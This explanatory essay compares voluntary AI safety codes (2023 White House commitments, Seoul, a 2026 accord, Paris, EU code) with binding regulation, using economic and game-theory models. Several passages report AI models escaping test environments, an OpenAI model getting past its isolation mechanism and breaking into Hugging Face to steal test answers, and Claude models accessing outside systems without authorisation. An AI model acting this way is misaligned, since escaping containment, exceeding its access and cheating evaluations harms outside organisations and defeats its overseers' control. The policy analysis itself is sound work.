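# Voluntary Codes of Conduct for AI Companies and How They Compare With Regulation

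## What voluntary codes are and which ones AI companies have signed

A voluntary code of conduct for AI companies is a set of commitments about how they build, test and release AI models, which a company can legally refuse to sign. Most of the codes now in use resulted from talks between governments and the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The White House obtained the first major one in July 2023. The G7 group of advanced economies, the British and South Korean governments and the European Union followed with their own, and by the end of 2026 the leading developers had each signed several.

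There are roughly three views on the value of voluntary codes. Some people think they are the best tool available while AI develops faster than legislatures can act. Others think only binding law will hold a company to commitments that hurt its business. A third group wants codes backed by law, the approach the EU chose. Much of the disagreement depends on which kind of code people mean, so the terms need to be defined first.

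### Four questions to ask of any rule

Under self-regulation, companies set, apply and check their own rules, with no legal penalty for breaking them. The clearest example is a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Under binding regulation, a legislature or other public body imposes a duty on every company in scope, and any company that breaches it faces a penalty. In co-regulation, which lies between the two, the law sets the duty and a code, often drafted with industry's help, details how to meet it. A voluntary code is a document that can be part of either self-regulation or co-regulation, depending on whether any law backs it.

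Instruments on this scale differ in who writes the rule, who may refuse it, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. Under pure self-regulation, the company writes the rule, can drop it at will, checks its own compliance, and faces at most some embarrassment for a breach. When a government brokers a code, officials help write the text, but any company may still decline to sign. Under co-regulation, a company that refuses the code must still meet the legal duty, which a regulator enforces. Under binding regulation, no company in scope may refuse, a public authority checks compliance, and a breach can bring a fine or a ban.

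The scale simplifies somewhat, because an instrument can be near the binding end on one question and near the voluntary end on another. A binding instrument can also be short-lived. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) class President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as mandatory, along with the EU's AI Act. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the Biden White House.

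### The 2023 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

Two of the eight commitments concern product safety. Companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learn about risks with governments and one another. Two more concern security. Companies promised to guard model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) and to pay bounties to outsiders who find flaws. The other four fall under public trust. Three of these promise ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what models can and cannot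 do, and research on societal risks. The fourth, a promise to support work on problems such as climate change and early cancer detection, does not restrict what companies do.

The commitments are loosely worded. For example, in the one on societal risks, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research", without specifying an amount of money, a date or what would count as fulfilling the commitment. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score the companies. They also point out that the same text covered companies in quite different businesses, so some firms that largely do not develop models promised to protect model weights.

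The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company well behind the leaders could therefore have signed and had no models covered for years. In September the White House closed that gap by changing the threshold to each company's own most advanced model, but the commitments still excluded models the company had already released.

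The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the commitments formally still apply. The White House created no mechanism to monitor what companies did or report it to the public, which Wang and colleagues consider the key flaw in the design.

### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

In October 2023, after negotiations that began at their Hiroshima summit, the G7 governments published an international code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven actions include assessing risks before and after release, reporting on capabilities and limits, securing the models, labelling AI-generated content and investing in safety research. They overlap heavily with the White House list. The G7 invited companies to follow the code but held no signing ceremony.

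The Hiroshima code differs from the 2023 commitments mainly because it later gained a public reporting scheme. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, opened the scheme in February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers, which lets readers compare companies' accounts. The OECD does not audit the answers, and companies that don't submit any face no penalty.

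The Seoul commitments of May 2024 go further. Sixteen companies signed at first, and a few more joined later. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI among the original group, making this the first of the codes signed by a Chinese developer. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that defines thresholds, the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable unless reduced. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below the thresholds.

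The 2023 commitments contain nothing like that last promise, which could require a company to give up a product. But each company sets its own threshold, and how much the promise restricts a company depends on where that threshold is. A company can keep the promise without ever withholding a model if it sets the threshold at an extreme level of danger, or defines it so vaguely that no test result could show a model had crossed it.

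### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The accord followed a series of incidents at three of these companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models got outside the test environment.

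The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults.
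- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and oversees repairs.

This scheme for managing a company leaves the company considerable discretion. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer whose weak controls worked as designed. The four layers also don't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, and they include no Seoul-style threshold at which a company would hold a model back.

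The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference to legislation vague but notes that it keeps a tougher federal regime possible. The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump described it as "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that he also suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". "Morally binding" also fairly describes the 2023 and Seoul commitments, because a company that breaks them may lose face but faces no penalty under the documents.

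Industry seems to have written the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who traced the idea to Zuckerberg's thinking during a state dinner the week before. According to reports collected in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he pitched it at that dinner, which Trump gave for China's president Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

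The September text included no dates. In early December, the six companies agreed on some dates with a government task force, including one for hiring their auditors, but the pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### The Paris Declaration and the EU code

On 9 November, six weeks after the accord, nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed another code, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both. Microsoft, which had declined to sign the accord, signed the declaration, as did the French developer Mistral. Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and the US government did not.

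In Paris, developers committed to disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training or internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep this promise without changing what it does. All the signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. That promise matters mainly where an authority has endorsed a standard without making it law, because companies must already obey the law. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

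The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code), published on 10 July 2025, is the only code in this group tied to a law, the EU's AI Act. Providers, the Act's term for companies that develop a model and place it on the EU market, may follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that refuses to sign must still meet its duties under the Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, enforces those duties.

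The table puts the four questions to each instrument, with the AI Act itself in the last row for comparison.

| Instrument | Who writes the rule | Who may refuse it | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | The White House, in talks with companies | Any company | Nobody has the task | Bad publicity at most |
| Hiroshima code | G7 governments | Any company | Companies report on themselves; the OECD publishes the reports | Bad publicity at most |
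| Seoul commitments | The British and South Korean governments, with companies | Any company | Each company, against thresholds it sets itself | Bad publicity at most |
| 2026 accord | Reportedly Meta's chief executive | Any company | An internal team, an auditor that the company hires, and a board committee | The company's board should see to repairs; no legal penalty |
| Paris Declaration | Governments and companies, at France's initiative | Any government or company | Independent evaluators "where appropriate"; national authorities for their own standards | No penalty under the declaration |
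| EU code | Independent experts, with input from industry and others | Any provider, though the duties in the AI Act remain | The AI Office | The AI Office can act under the AI Act, including by fines |
| AI Act | EU legislators | No provider in scope | The AI Office, for general-purpose models | Fines and other orders |

### Three tests of whether a code works

People who disagree about whether a code works are often applying different tests. One test is whether companies keep their promises, which is hard to establish because a company can keep a promise without publishing evidence of it. For example, a company may guard its model weights well but release nothing about how it does so. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, among the 2023 commitments, only the one on public reporting requires companies to disclose anything to the public.

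A company may also keep a promise without changing what it does. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do this sort of testing. So a separate test of a code is additionality, the part of a company's conduct that would not have occurred without the code. Measuring it requires estimating what a company would have done without signing. Comparing signatories with other companies can mislead, because companies that already take safety seriously may be the most likely to sign, and they would look better even if signing had no effect. Wang and colleagues recommend measures such as a public report six months after signing on what each company did for each commitment, partly to show whether anything changed. The 2023 signatories did not have to say what they would have done without the commitments,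 though a company's own account of this would be weak evidence.

Codes can also be judged by whether they reduce harm. A change in companies' conduct may not reduce harm, either because the new precautions do not work or because the damage comes from a company that never signed. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all signed both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments before their models reached beyond their test environments in 2026. The codes did not prevent those incidents, but it is much less clear whether there would have been more of them, or worse ones, without the codes. For the catastrophes that most worry the drafters, there are no recorded cases to compare yet.

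## The case for relying on voluntary codes

Supporters of voluntary codes point out that a law on AI can take years to pass, while companies can agree on a code within weeks and rewrite it when the models change. The people who draft laws also usually know less about the models than the people who build them. The Trump administration and Meta are the most prominent defenders of this approach. After six companies signed the 2026 accord, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would "stick to a self-regulatory framework" for major developers.

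David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has given the fullest version of the administration's argument. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called the fears about AI "a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline developers, because a company whose model does damage can lose lawsuits and customers. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down on their own, but he objected to the antitrust waiver they wanted from the government and to their proposal for an approval process that would override product liability.

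Product liability is binding law, so Sacks is in effect proposing voluntary precautions before release and legal penalties after harm. That works best when damage is modest and easy to trace. No developer could pay for a pandemic that its model helped someone start, and a company has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond those that would bankrupt it. Liability and safety rules can also coexist. The EU has the AI Act, and from 9 December 2026 it also applies strict liability to standalone software, so an injured person need not prove negligence.

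### Speed

The 2026 accord shows how quickly companies can agree on a code. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), the idea came out of a talk between Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner. Six company leaders signed the accord about a week later. By comparison, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

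Zuckerberg described the result as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". He has a point, since a modest text that rivals will sign may do more good than a strict one they refuse. But the companies probably agreed so quickly partly because the accord contained little that was new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices.

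A quick agreement may be worth little if nobody checks whether companies follow it. The deadlines that the signatories agreed in December, which Stan lists, partly address this concern. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

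The accord had a schedule for checks about nine weeks after the signing, far sooner than a legislature would have managed. However, the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and hiring an auditor does not show whether the controls work. It would be fairer to compare codes and laws by how soon someone outside the company can confirm a change in its conduct, and the accord has not yet produced a confirmed change.

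### Knowledge that only developers have

Developers see a model's behaviour during training, months before any outsider can use it. They also know which tests are no longer informative and which safeguards their own staff have broken. A government that writes rules without this knowledge may require tests that miss the danger. This is much of the reason for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work out shared safety practices. The 2026 signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, according to Deutscher.

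Trump also said that the signatories are "really going to be policing each other" because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). An accident at one company could lead to regulation of all of them. Rivals also have the expertise to judge each other's precautions, although they cannot easily see inside each other's laboratories.

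Companies also do not always act on what their staff know. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A regulator who had seen those warnings might have insisted on a response. Experts can also miss problems. OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Officials probably would not have spotted that weakness before OpenAI's engineers did, so this failure is less clearly an argument for regulation.

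Relying on developers' knowledge can also leave everyone else unable to judge the rules. In August 2026, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish its voluntary framework for vetting models before release, so only a select group of companies would know the details. There can be good reasons to keep a test secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a published one. But independent researchers cannot then judge whether the tests are any good.

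### Revision, reach and trial runs

Codes are easier to correct than statutes. In 2023 the White House needed only two months to fix the threshold that had left many companies' models outside its commitments. If the threshold had been in a statute, Congress would have had to pass an amendment. But a company can weaken its own rules just as easily, for instance when a competitor pulls ahead. The value of this flexibility therefore depends on who has to agree to a change. A jointly negotiated code offers more protection against weakening than a safety framework that one company can rewrite alone.

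A code can also cover companies in countries that would never agree on a common law. American and Chinese developers both signed the Seoul commitments, which required no treaty. Some laws also apply abroad. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. In ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, the Forrester analyst Enza Iannopollo called the Act's requirements "the only binding set of rules on AI with global reach". Codes therefore add the most coverage for developers that sell little or nothing in Europe.

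Finally, a code lets companies try different methods before a law requires one. Nobody yet knows the best way to test whether a model is dangerous, and a law that required today's tests might keep companies running them long after better ones existed. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) raised the possibility that voluntary reviews could become binding rules, and the 2026 accord leaves room for that. But legislators can learn from a trial only if they see the results, which is another reason to worry about unpublished frameworks and audits. Some developers already want to move to binding rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing in July 2026, two months before he signed the accord.

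### Meta's objections to the EU code

Meta signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord, but it refused to sign the EU code in July 2025. In a LinkedIn post quoted by ITPro, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited "legal uncertainties" and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

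The complaint about scope should trouble anyone who values codes for being voluntary. A company may suspect that refusing to sign will bring closer scrutiny from the AI Office. If the code contains more than the Act requires, companies could feel pressed to accept duties that no legislator voted for. The American codes do not create this difficulty, since no regulator backs them.

Kaplan's point about uncertainty is weaker. A provider that refuses the code has to work out how to comply with the Act without an agreed method. Some of the uncertainty came from the law itself. Dirk Schrader of the security company Netwrix told ITPro that the burden of the Act's cybersecurity rules would depend on technical specifications that did not exist yet. Google and OpenAI signed the code despite facing the same uncertainty.

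### Why the threat of a law makes companies volunteer

Economists who study pollution argue that profit-seeking companies accept voluntary codes that cost them money to avoid something worse. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) is the classic treatment of this idea.

The core of the argument fits in one line. Let Cm be what a mandate would cost the company, p the probability that a mandate will arrive if the company does not sign, and Cv the cost of the code. A company that minimises its expected costs, and believes that signing will keep the mandate away, accepts the code if

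Cv ≤ p × Cm

Suppose a mandate would cost a company $100 million. If the company sees a 30% chance of a mandate and signing a voluntary code would prevent it, the company will accept a code that costs up to $30 million. If the chance is only 5%, its limit is $5 million. The limit is also lower if signing only makes a mandate less likely. A code that cut the chance from 30% to 20% would be worth only $10 million to the company.

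A $30 million code costs the company the same amount it would spend on average if it waited for the legislature. The public can still benefit because the spending is certain and starts now. The same money may also achieve more. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) points out that voluntary agreements can reduce compliance costs by leaving companies free to choose their methods.

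There is some evidence that threats work this way. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) reason that citizens must spend time and money to organise and lobby for a law. If firms clean up enough in advance, the remaining benefit of a law is no longer worth that effort. Using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, they found that firms cut their toxic chemical releases when the threat grew. The proxy is imperfect, because places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution, and firms might respond to them even if no law were likely. The theory also implies that firms need only do enough to keep their critics from organising, which may be much less than a good law would require.

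If the argument is right, codes will be weak when the threat of a law fades. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, adds that governments may turn to voluntary agreements as a weak tool when political opposition rules out a stronger one. Companies can also reduce the threat themselves, since lobbying that lowers p lets them offer a weaker code that is still acceptable. Trump called off a planned AI safety executive order on 21 May 2026, hours before the signing ceremony, after Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk intervened, according to X-Risk Daily's *Trump abruptly cancels AI safety executive order* (2026). The threat did not vanish, though. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulation. An accord that has no penalties and mostly asks for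 practices companies already had is about what the theory would predict when the threat is low but real.

Companies also have a reason to leave voluntary commitments to their rivals. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that can avoid a tax by jointly meeting an emissions target. They found that although each firm would prefer its rivals to make the cuts, a sub-group of firms still has an incentive to take part. This suggests that the 2026 accord can survive without Microsoft and Amazon. However, AI differs from pollution in that a single careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas the public gets a good part of the benefit if half an industry cuts its emissions.

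### A model in which promises beat blanket rules

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) make a different argument for codes. They worry that a regulator who punishes all risk-taking will also stop risks worth taking.

In the model, two developers race for a large prize, which they share if they tie. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and keep its speed at 1, or skips them, which costs nothing and raises its speed to s. A developer that skipped precautions loses everything with probability r, the chance of a disaster.

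If the prize is large enough, the costs along the way hardly matter, and the incentives follow from a short calculation:

- Two careful developers each get half the prize at normal speed. Two careless ones each get half the prize s times as fast, but keep it only with probability 1 − r. Carelessness is therefore better for the pair if s(1 − r) > 1, or r < 1 − 1/s.
- A careless developer beats a careful one and takes the whole prize. Against an opponent equally likely to be careful or careless, skipping precautions pays if 3s(1 − r) > 1, or r < 1 − 1/(3s).

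With s = 1.5, both developers do best by skipping precautions when the risk of disaster is below 33%. Above about 78%, self-interest is enough to make them careful. Between those values, they would be better off if both were careful, but competition pushes each towards carelessness.

A regulator who knew how risky a technology was could limit punishment for carelessness to the middle range of risk. Han and colleagues doubt that anyone can know the risk early in a technology's life, so they instead let each developer choose, before the race, whether to promise to take precautions. The promise holds only if both developers make it. If one breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution such as the EU can punish the offender by slowing it down, though a developer that imposes the punishment also loses some speed. Developers that never made a promise go unpunished.

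The researchers then calculated what happens in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns most. Some developers keep their promises and punish cheats, some keep their promises but leave the punishing to others, and some make promises and break them. The rest promise nothing and are either careful or careless.

At low risk, openly careless developers came to dominate, which is the best outcome for the group. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, developers who kept their promises and punished cheats dominated instead. At higher risks, most developers were careful without promising. When Han and colleagues removed the option to promise and allowed punishment of any carelessness, the results were worse. Effective punishment that put little burden on the punisher suppressed much of the worthwhile risk-taking, while punishment that burdened the punisher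 heavily left a lot of carelessness in the middle range. Promises reduced both problems, and the results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

The promise-keepers succeed partly because they skip precautions when the other developer refuses to promise, so that developer gains no head start. A real company that followed this strategy would have to drop its safeguards whenever a rival declined to sign, which is not what the drafters of safety codes want.

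The model also includes only the developers' own gains and losses, not harm to bystanders. Carelessness at low risk is best for the developers, but if a disaster could kill people outside the industry, society would want precautions at much lower levels of risk. The main concern would then be the openly careless developers, whom nobody punishes in this scheme.

The result depends most on punishing those who break their word. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Developers in the model always know whether their partner skipped precautions, whereas real companies would need audits or leaks to find out. Han and colleagues suggest damage to a cheat's public reputation as one sanction, and legal contracts as a way to enforce the promises. Their commitments are thus voluntary to enter but binding afterwards, unlike the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments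 or the 2026 accord. Trump's idea that the signatories will police each other comes closest to the model, but they have few ways to punish an offender beyond public criticism. If they jointly cut off an offender's chips or cloud computing, they could face an antitrust suit, and Sacks opposes giving AI companies a waiver.

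## The case for binding regulation

Supporters of binding law doubt that companies will keep taking voluntary precautions under competition. A company that spends more on safety than its rivals has less money and computing power left for improving its models, and it may lose customers to a company that took fewer precautions. A voluntary code may also fail to cover the least careful developers, because they can decline to sign. Companies that do sign can rewrite their promises once keeping them costs money, and several developers have already loosened their safety frameworks. Much of the damage from an accident would also fall on people who had no say in the precautions.

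Some heads of AI companies make this case. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the 2026 accord in September. Two months later, he warned against trusting "self-regulation by large tech companies" to solve the whole problem, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He argued that one careless company could endanger the public even if the others were careful.

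### Why cutting safety can be the best reply

A game with invented numbers illustrates the competition argument. Two companies, each with a turnover of €20 billion, compete for €1 billion a year in profit from a new generation of models. Proper safety work costs each of them €100 million. If both do the work, or both skip it, they split the €1 billion equally. If only one skips it, that company releases its model sooner and takes €700 million. Skipping the work also raises the risk of an accident that would scare customers away from the whole industry. Each company that skips it therefore costs itself and its rival an average of €80 million each.

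The table shows what each company earns in millions of euros, with company A's profit first.

| | B does the safety work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A does the safety work | 400, 400 | 120, 620 |
| A skips it | 620, 120 | 340, 340 |

If B is careful, A earns €620 million by skipping the work and €400 million by doing it. If B is careless, A earns €340 million by skipping the work and €120 million by doing it. Either way, A gains €220 million by skipping, and the same is true for B, so both skip. Each then earns €340 million instead of the €400 million it would have earned if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the real companies. A mutual promise to be careful doesn't change the numbers in the table, so each company still gains by breaking it.

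The table leaves out losses to anyone outside the two companies. Suppose each company that skips the work also exposes outsiders to an expected loss of €300 million. Even if the two companies could make a reliable deal, they would have no financial reason to count that loss, and they would skip any precaution that cost them more than it saved them. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small case of harm to outsiders. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

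*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. Without a common rule, the companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting the computing power used to make models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and much of the benefit disappears. Gan also finds that the 2026 accord would not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed, although its audits could reduce the risk in other ways.

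Those figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the rewards for speed so that the model's companies would choose that pace. The model shows how little one company's restraint might achieve if real companies are racing this hard, but it cannot show that they are.

Some economists doubt that AI companies are stuck in a race. In a one-time game, no company can respond to a rival's betrayal, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. It finds that either racing or restraint can be stable at intermediate levels of risk. A firm may hold back today because it knows that speeding up would start a race tomorrow. But Gan notes that this restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.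 Mandatory inspection could help sustain it, even if the fines were modest.

Competition can also reward safety, but only when customers or recruits notice the difference, and few of them can judge how well a developer has guarded against a rare catastrophe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) excludes catastrophic risks and studies ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. In its analysis, competing businesses spend more on preventing these errors than would maximise their joint profit, because a firm with fewer accidents can take business from its rivals. The developer that supplies the AI model may still spend too little, because it captures only part of the benefit. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of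 Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and those companies usually then took more interest in the practice.

### How large a penalty has to be

A legal penalty changes the payoffs. Let G be what a company gains by breaking a rule, F the fine, and p the chance that the regulator detects the breach and makes the company pay. A company that cares only about expected profit keeps the rule if

p × F > G

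In the game above, G is €220 million. A fine of 3% of turnover, the AI Act's ceiling for providers of general-purpose models, would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected penalty is €120 million, so the company still gains €100 million by skipping the work. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the chance of detection above about 37%, or the legislature would have to raise the fine above €1.1 billion, which is 5.5% of turnover.

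At a 40% chance of detection, the expected penalty is €240 million, which makes doing the work more profitable for a company whether its rival is careful or careless. A company that does the work earns €400 million against a careful rival and €120 million against a careless one, compared with €380 million and €100 million if it skips the work.

A 20% chance of detection isn't especially pessimistic, because the regulator must discover the breach, prove it and decide to act. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, the overall chance is about 22%. The gain could also be much larger than in this example, and a company that expects to dominate the industry might accept almost any fine. A power to block the model's release would deter such breaches better than a fine because it takes away the gain.

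A law that nobody enforces fails the same condition as a code without penalties, because the size of the fine makes no difference when p, the probability of a penalty, is zero. A code could meet the condition if companies that broke it reliably lost enough customers, staff or investors.

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US government's foreign-investment committee. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026), he argues that AI companies will not slow down until safety failures cost them more than racing ahead earns them. By law, his committee's agreements had to be verifiable and enforceable. The signatories of the 2026 accord wrote only that they "believe each company should" adopt the four layers of controls, wording that Martin considers too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

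### Who is asking for law

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace.

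The employees' statement is better evidence that insiders accept the competition argument than that they agree on a remedy. It did not call for a particular law or an immediate slowdown. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

Amodei was more specific on 30 November, when he proposed legislation with five elements. Stanton describes them as follows:

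- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or deployed one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Evaluators from outside would work within each company, with roughly the access that an employee has.
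- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The gap fits the competition argument, since a company can accept a longer delay when its rivals face the same one. Amodei also rejects David Sacks's view that product liability is enough discipline. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him asking for regulation in addition to liability and saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

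The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was much weaker. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models, but the companies could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

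Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim objected that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft would require the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but did not mention the harm from leaving it on the market. Hashim did consider the draft's security provisions better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

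Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws. He also defended the draft, saying that it translated proposals the company had made months earlier and left out some of what the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei's November outline, which includes licensed testers and leaves room for state laws, is closer to what the critics asked for. But it is only an outline, and the weaknesses people found in October were mostly in the details.

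In June, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

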